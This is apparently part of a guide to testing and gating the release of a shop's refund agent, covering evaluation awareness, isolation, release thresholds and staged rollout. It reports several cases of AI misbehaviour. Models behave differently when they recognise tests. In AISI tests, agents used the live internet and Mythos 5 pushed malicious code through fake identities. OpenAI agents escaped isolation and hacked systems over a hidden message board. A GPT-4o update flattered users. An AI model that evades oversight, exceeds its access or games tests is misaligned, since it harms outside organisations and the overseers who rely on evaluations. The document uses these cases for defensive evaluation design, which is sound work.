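Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can find patterns linked to tests and suppress them. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts how Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This is the best evidence that awareness of being tested can cause good behaviour, although suppressing a pattern may have other effects too. The shop can't run this kind of experiment on a model it rents.

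### How much does awareness weaken the results?

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Bharadwaj summarises research by the company Goodfire and AISI, which found that newer open-weight models say this more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

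Other studies find little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, where the gap is the difference between their willingness to comply with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they did not. It also cites a 2026 study in which remarks about tests had limited effect on behaviour.

These findings are compatible, because a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that awareness significantly changed safety behaviour, but differently in different models. The shop therefore can't infer much about the model it plans to use from a small average effect across many models. Models are also more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, according to research cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. Awareness probably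 has little effect on whether the agent can find Dana's order. It could matter more in the adversarial and fairness tests, where good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

The shop can make its tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that an agent's awareness of being tested depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the setting looks, so a believable request helps more than a detailed fake website. Small traces can still reveal a test. When the AI Security Institute asked an agent to explore its surroundings, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out the operator's full name, partly from domain names in the network settings. In the shop's tests, a tool called "refund_test" or a database in which every customer joined on the same day could be such a trace.

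Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores alongside test results. The shop could have the agent's model classify its test transcripts, but before launch it has no real chats by the agent to compare them with. Chats handled by staff are a poor substitute, because the model might tell them apart from the tests only because a person wrote the replies. The shop can make a useful comparison once the agent has served some real customers.

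### Two tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents in two cybersecurity tests acted against real organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted on the live internet. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

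In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert exposed it on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

In the other incident, OpenAI was testing several models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way out through a shared internal service, exchanged messages there, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. An OpenAI team had noticed some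 of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't learn of its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

Both incidents grew out of attempts to pass a test. OpenAI says a main cause was that its models searched for answers online. The models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with correct instructions. Still, every task should give the agent an acceptable way to stop, which in the shop is a handover to staff.

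AISI's incident is also relevant to evaluation awareness. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

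### Isolation, permissions and a stop procedure

A refund agent with four tools is far less dangerous than an agent built to hack networks and run with its safeguards off, but it needs the same precautions. AISI (2026) says in its follow-up that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The shop's most likely accident is a test copy that still holds the live payment password, so that 1,000 simulated refunds pay out real money.

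| Part of the plan | What the shop would write |
|---|---|
| Isolation | The test copy can't reach the live payments system, real customers' inboxes or the open internet. Each trial starts from a clean copy and shares no storage with other trials. |
| Permissions | The agent's passwords work only in the test copy. It can use its four tools and nothing else. |
| Stop procedure | Software watches each run live and ends it if the agent tries to connect elsewhere or exceeds 50 tool calls. A named person can halt every run without asking for approval. |

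The list includes shared storage because agents in both incidents left messages for each other, on a public code-hosting site in AISI's test and in a shared internal service in OpenAI's. It also includes live monitoring because both organisations took days to notice what was happening.

An isolated test can still be realistic if the test copy includes a simulated payments system and courier that respond as the real ones do, including with delays and errors.

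Before the final run, the team should try to reach a live service from inside the test copy and confirm that it can't. It should also rehearse the stop procedure, including cancelling the agent's passwords, saving the logs and telling anyone affected outside the shop. The plan also needs a rule for scoring a trial that the monitor ends. If the agent caused the stop, the trial counts as a failure, and someone reads the transcript before testing resumes.

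## How do the results become a decision to release?

The shop should release its agent only if the agent passes every test for serious harm, reliability and unequal treatment. If it passes, the shop can then weigh its speed against its cost. If the shop averaged the scores for all five instead, an agent that sends refunds to the wrong people could still score well by being fast and cheap.

### Why the five parts don't make one score

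An average can hide a failure that should stop the release on its own. In the case study *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, one version of an AI assistant completed every task, kept track of every conversation and passed 97% of its safety tests, but cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. These four scores average 87%.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives a hypothetical example closer to the shop's agent. An agent approves product reviews, and a new instruction raises its total score from 91.0% to 93.5%. However, the new version also approves 3 of the 20 reviews that contain personal data, while the old version approved none of them.

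When several measures are combined into one score, the choice of weights can decide the result. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines up to six measures, with separate weights for teams that care most about cost, risk or speed. One model scored 0.56 with the cost weights, 0.69 with the risk weights and 0.75 with the speed weights in three runs with otherwise identical settings. Its cost and speed hardly differed between the runs, and its answers matched their sources best in the run with the lowest score. Under Maiorano's method, a system that breaks a policy rule fails regardless of its score.

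The shop should check the limits on severe harm first and then costs, as Abbas and colleagues recommend. Calibration is the exception, because failing it only rules out handovers based on the agent's confidence.

### The shop's gate on one page

A gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns test results into a decision to release, hold or reject the agent. In the table, "interval" means the 95% interval, clustered by task when the team repeats trials.

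| Test | Sample | Threshold | Interval rule | Owner | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | 100 scripted calls that break a rule | The software blocks all 100 | None | Payments engineer | Stop testing and repair the block |
| Golden tasks, graded by code | 200 tasks, 5 trials each | 85% of trials pass | All of it above 85% | Support manager | Revise the agent and test it on new tasks |
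| False statements, graded by staff | One conversation per task | Under 5% contain one | All of it below 5% (at most 3 of 200) | Support manager | Same |
| Severe attacks | 15 scenarios, 200 attempts each | No success | None | Security lead | Close the route, then attack again |
| Other attacks | 45 scenarios, 25 attempts each | At most 4 scenarios beaten | None | Security lead | Same |
| Harmless twins | 60 requests, 5 trials each | Under 10% refused | All of it below 10% | Support manager | Revise the agent and write new twins |
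| Fairness | 200 tasks, 5 trials per name group | Pass rates within 5 points | All of it within ±5 points | Compliance lead | Keep the agent offline while the compliance lead reads the transcripts |
| Calibration | The golden trials | The four conditions set earlier | As set there | Data analyst | Release without confidence-based handovers |
| Speed | 1,000 chats, 20 at once | p95 wait for a reply under 20 seconds | All of it below 20 seconds | Engineering lead | Hold or waive |
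| Cost | The golden trials | Under $2 per correct case | Must hold even if a mistake costs $60 | Finance lead | Hold or waive |

Most of these thresholds are business choices. The $2 limit, for instance, is half of what a case costs when staff handle it.

The attack tests have no interval because attackers' attempts aren't a random sample. The threshold for severe attacks is deliberately hard to meet. In Anthropic's tests, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded in nearly every scenario, even with safeguards on. An agent that protects customer data only through its own judgement would therefore probably fail. The shop could pass by limiting the order lookup to the orders of the customer who has passed the identity check. Each success in the other attacks costs the shop at most $100, so it can tolerate a few.

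### A five-part gate in practice

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* is a rare record of a release gate in use. The system it tested was a marketing assistant made of eight agents. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was not yet open to customers. Its developer ran the gate 38 times over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases. The main test suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, though a few diagnostic runs used smaller sets, down to 13.

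| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept in multi-turn research | At least 90% | Always 100% |
| p95 response time | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Sources cited where needed | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

The thresholds came from earlier trial use. For example, testers tended to give up after 15 seconds. The gate promoted a version that met all five thresholds and held one that narrowly missed any of them. It rejected a version if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold (below 56% for sources).

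The gate promoted 36 versions, held none and rejected two. The rejected versions were the first two it tested, and both cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them. An ablation recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Both rejected versions would have passed without the rule on sources, and removing the safety rule changed no decisions.

The ablation is weaker evidence than it seems. The study counts two versions as severe failures because the full gate rejected them. The gate rejected both for their sources, so removing the rule on sources was bound to let them through. No outside evidence, such as user complaints, shows that these two versions were worse than the other 36.

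The safety measure gave the developer almost no information about individual versions. Runs with the same number of tests always got the same score, such as 97% with 59 or 86 tests and 96% with 106. The same few tests probably failed each time.

The study also compared the gate with other graders on 60 cases, 20 of which the gate had failed. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the gate on 63% of the cases, for a kappa of 0.13. Two human graders had kappas of 0.17 and 0.00. The author argues that the gate and the judge detect different faults. This explains why the judge accepted 13 of the 20 failed cases, all of which had failed for slowness or for taking the wrong internal route, faults that aren't visible in the answer. But the judge also rejected 9 of the 40 cases the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and cut-off answers. If the judge was right about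 these, a score near 98% for completed tasks was far too high.

The study covers one system and has one author, whose team wrote the questions. It shows that a small team can run a gate like this on every change, at a median of about seven minutes per run, but it can't show how often the gate's decisions were right. The published pseudocode also treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time, so it would reject a version for answering quickly. The real gate evidently didn't do that, but the error is a good reason for the shop to test its gate on invented results before relying on it.

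### Should every safety trial have to pass?

The case study's 95% safety threshold leaves room for borderline requests. In November 2026, Song proposed a much stricter rule, under which each safety case gets three to five trials and must pass all of them. For quality rules, only 95% of cases must pass all their trials. The argument for the stricter safety rule is that a forbidden action, even if it occurs in only one trial out of five, would be a breach if it happened with a real customer.

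Song is right that 95% is too low for serious breaches. If 190 of 200 safety trials pass, the true rate could be anywhere from 91% to 97%. Even a true rate of 95% would be unacceptable for identity checks, because the shop would skip the check on 500 of its 10,000 refunds a month.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the agent is safe. Suppose the shop tests 20 safety cases five times each. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of trials would have a 37% chance of passing all 100. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 100 independent trials leaves a breach rate of up to 3% possible, and repeats of the same 20 cases are weaker evidence because they aren't fully independent.

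Requiring a perfect score also makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. The agent with a 1% breach rate would pass all 13 trials 88% of the time, but would pass all 300 only 5% of the time. In the case study, the only two runs with a perfect safety score were the two with 13 tests. A plan that requires a perfect score therefore also has to specify the number of trials.

Grader errors also matter more under this rule. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of good trials, a flawless agent would get a perfect score on 100 trials only 13% of the time. Song reduces this problem by checking safety rules with code.

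The shop should adopt the zero-failure rule, so that one severe breach stops the release until the team has closed the route that allowed it. If a run has no breaches, the shop should report the highest breach rate consistent with its sample size, and should not claim that breaches never happen.

### How often is a gate wrong?

Suppose an acceptable agent has a 95% chance of passing each of five independent release gates. Its chance of passing all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the gates would reject nearly one acceptable agent in four. To pass all five 95% of the time, the agent would need about a 99% chance at each. Gates often share trials, so their results aren't independent, but if the chance at each is 95%, the chance of passing all five is still between 75% and 95%.

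The shop's own gate has this problem. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the golden tasks and half the time on the rest averages 90%, and would pass the golden-task line about 88% of the time. If it also makes a false statement in 1% of conversations, it would pass the false-statement line 86% of the time. Its chance of passing both is about 76%, before counting any other test. More tasks or a lower threshold would raise that chance, but the team has to choose between them before the final run.

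Gates also let bad versions through. Zeloni and colleagues simulated a gate that estimates the probability that a new version is more than three points worse than the current one. The gate sends the version to a person if that probability reaches 40% and blocks it at 80%. With 200 test cases, it promoted 22% of the versions that were truly five points worse, and blocked or sent to a person 24% of those that hadn't changed. With 20 cases, those figures rose to 33% and 49%. Simply comparing the two pass rates promoted more of the worse versions, 29% with 200 cases and 42% with 20. The simulation generated the two versions' results independently. The shop can instead run both versions on the same tasks and compare them with McNemar's test, which should reduce both kinds of error.

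Ren and Ahn tested a gate on real traffic in November 2026, using 8,537 turns from 1,136 users of their business-analysis agent. They randomly split the users into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any difference the gate reported was a false alarm. When the gate treated each turn as independent, at least one of its seven measures raised a false alarm in 98% of the splits. Seven independent tests would raise one about 30% of the time. The excess came from heavy users, whose many similar turns could shift a rate. Ren and Ahn then clustered the results by user and set new alarm limits using half of the splits. On the remaining splits, false alarms fell to 4.5%.

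Next, they planted defects in one half of the users' logs, for example by blanking answers, and measured how large a defect had to be before the gate caught it 80% of the time.

| What got worse | Normal level | Smallest rise caught |
|---|---|---|
| Failed turns | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Failed long reports | 8.0% | 9.7 points |
| Response time in normal mode | 40 seconds | 46% |
| Users repeating a request | 13.6% | 18.1 points |
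| Users repeating a request after a failure | 51.5% | 35.5 points |
| Naming the operating company unprompted | 1.6% | 2.1 points |
| Using the file-summary template with no file | 1.1% | 1.5 points |

The gate detected problems reliably only when failures nearly doubled. The planted defects affected users at random, while a real fault might affect only one kind of request, and the gate hasn't yet been used on a real release. Still, a shop with about a thousand users in a trial shouldn't expect live traffic to reveal small declines, so it has to find them with the golden tasks.

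### Borderline and missing results

The agent passes that line if the whole interval lies on the right side of the threshold, and the shop rejects the version if the whole interval lies on the wrong side. If the interval includes the threshold, the decision is to hold. For example, an 88% pass rate on the golden tasks with an interval from 84% to 91% is a hold. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after changes, likewise sends inconclusive results to a person.

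The team should allow for one extension in the plan, such as 100 new tasks, and specify how it will combine the results. Repeating the test until the agent passes would defeat the purpose of the gate. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing a single attempt, but nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of four independent attempts.

A missing result can't count as a pass. When Liu and colleagues tested a shopping agent, usage limits interrupted 132 of 171 attempts, so a score based on the rest would have covered fewer than a quarter of the attempts. They record "unknown" and "not run" separately from "pass" and "fail". In Zeloni and colleagues' gate, missing evidence can lead only to a review or to "not evaluable". The shop can copy Song's rule for cases a grader can't decide, which treats them as failures on safety rules but leaves them out of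 the quality score and counts them separately.

### Who signs, and what they can waive

The owner of each line confirms its result, and one named person, such as the shop's head of operations, signs the release. That person can waive the speed and cost lines, but a waiver should state the reason, the measured result and an expiry date. Nobody can waive the other thresholds under deadline pressure. If one of those thresholds turns out to be wrong, the team writes a new version of the plan and runs the test again.

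The person who signs off a release also needs the power to stop one that has passed every test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update, withdrew it within days and called the launch the wrong decision. It now allows concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the test results are good. The shop could give its senior support staff the same right to hold a release, provided they write down which conversations worried them.

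The approval a change needs should depend on its risk. The AWS guidance *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends automatic approval for low-risk changes and review by experts and business owners for high-risk ones, including those that give the agent more autonomy. This keeps small fixes from waiting weeks for a committee, while still requiring a proper review before someone raises the refund limit to $500.

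### Releasing in stages

Passing the gate should earn the agent a small share of real chats.

| Stage | What the agent does | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Proposes an action in 300 refund chats while staff decide | Staff find no severe error |
| 5% of customers | Acts alone, with staff reading a daily sample | A month passes without a severe error, and failures stay within the plan's limit |
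| 25% of customers | Same | Same |
| Everyone | Same | – |

The early stages of the rollout mainly limit the damage. If the agent failed 15% of real cases rather than the expected 10%, a month at 5% of the shop's traffic would produce 25 extra failures instead of the 500 at full traffic. OpenAI's GPT-4o update reached all users in about a day, before the company had seen the problem. The shop should assign customers to the agent at random and keep each customer in the same group, so that it can cluster the results by customer.

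Each stage also needs a rollback procedure. AWS warns that teams that never rehearse a rollback discover missing permissions and mismatched versions during their first real incident. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours. Restoring the old agent doesn't recover money already paid out, so the shop's plan should also specify who checks the refunds that the withdrawn version issued.

### Which changes need which tests again?

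Small changes can make an agent worse in ways that a narrow set of tests misses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that told its coding agent to write shorter messages. The change passed several weeks of internal tests. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set, and one test showed a 3% drop. Two other changes had also made the agent worse, one by lowering its default level of reasoning and the other by introducing a fault in how the software stored earlier reasoning. The underlying model service was unaffected. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to the agent's instructions.

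The shop can usually afford to run all 1,000 golden trials after a change, since they cost about $450. Selecting only the tests that a change is likely to affect is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, where the code often shows which tests those are. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one company's agent, points out that a change to an agent doesn't directly show which questions it will affect.

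| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model, including a replacement the provider imposes | The whole gate, with new staff labels for any judge |
| Instructions | Golden tasks and severe attacks for every edit, and the whole gate before release |
| Tool or permission | The whole gate, after the team has updated the threat model |
| Judge | The new judge on conversations staff have already labelled, then both agent versions with the new judge |
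| User mix | Golden-task scores and calibration weighted to the new mix, the group comparison and the load test, plus new tasks for new types of case |

The first two rows broadly follow *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which runs a fixed set of important cases after any change of model, provider or prompt template, and after major updates to the documents the system uses. Song counts a model change forced by the provider as a release, because behaviour can change even if the team hasn't edited its code.

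A new agent needs new labels even if the judge stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 tasks with known results. The judges made different errors on different versions, and accepted more of the failed work from stronger agents. Correcting a new version's score with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In a smaller test on customer-service tasks, one judge ranked an agent higher even though its official score was nine points lower, because the judge penalised a habit of the other agent that did not affect the official scores.

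A new judge model can also make errors that the old one didn't, even when it is better overall. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 made errors in 6.7% of the assessments that Llama 3 had got right.

A change in the user mix is the easiest to miss because nobody on the team makes it. The shop could compare each month's chats with the mix recorded in the plan, and retest when the share of any common type of case, such as gift-card refunds, doubles.
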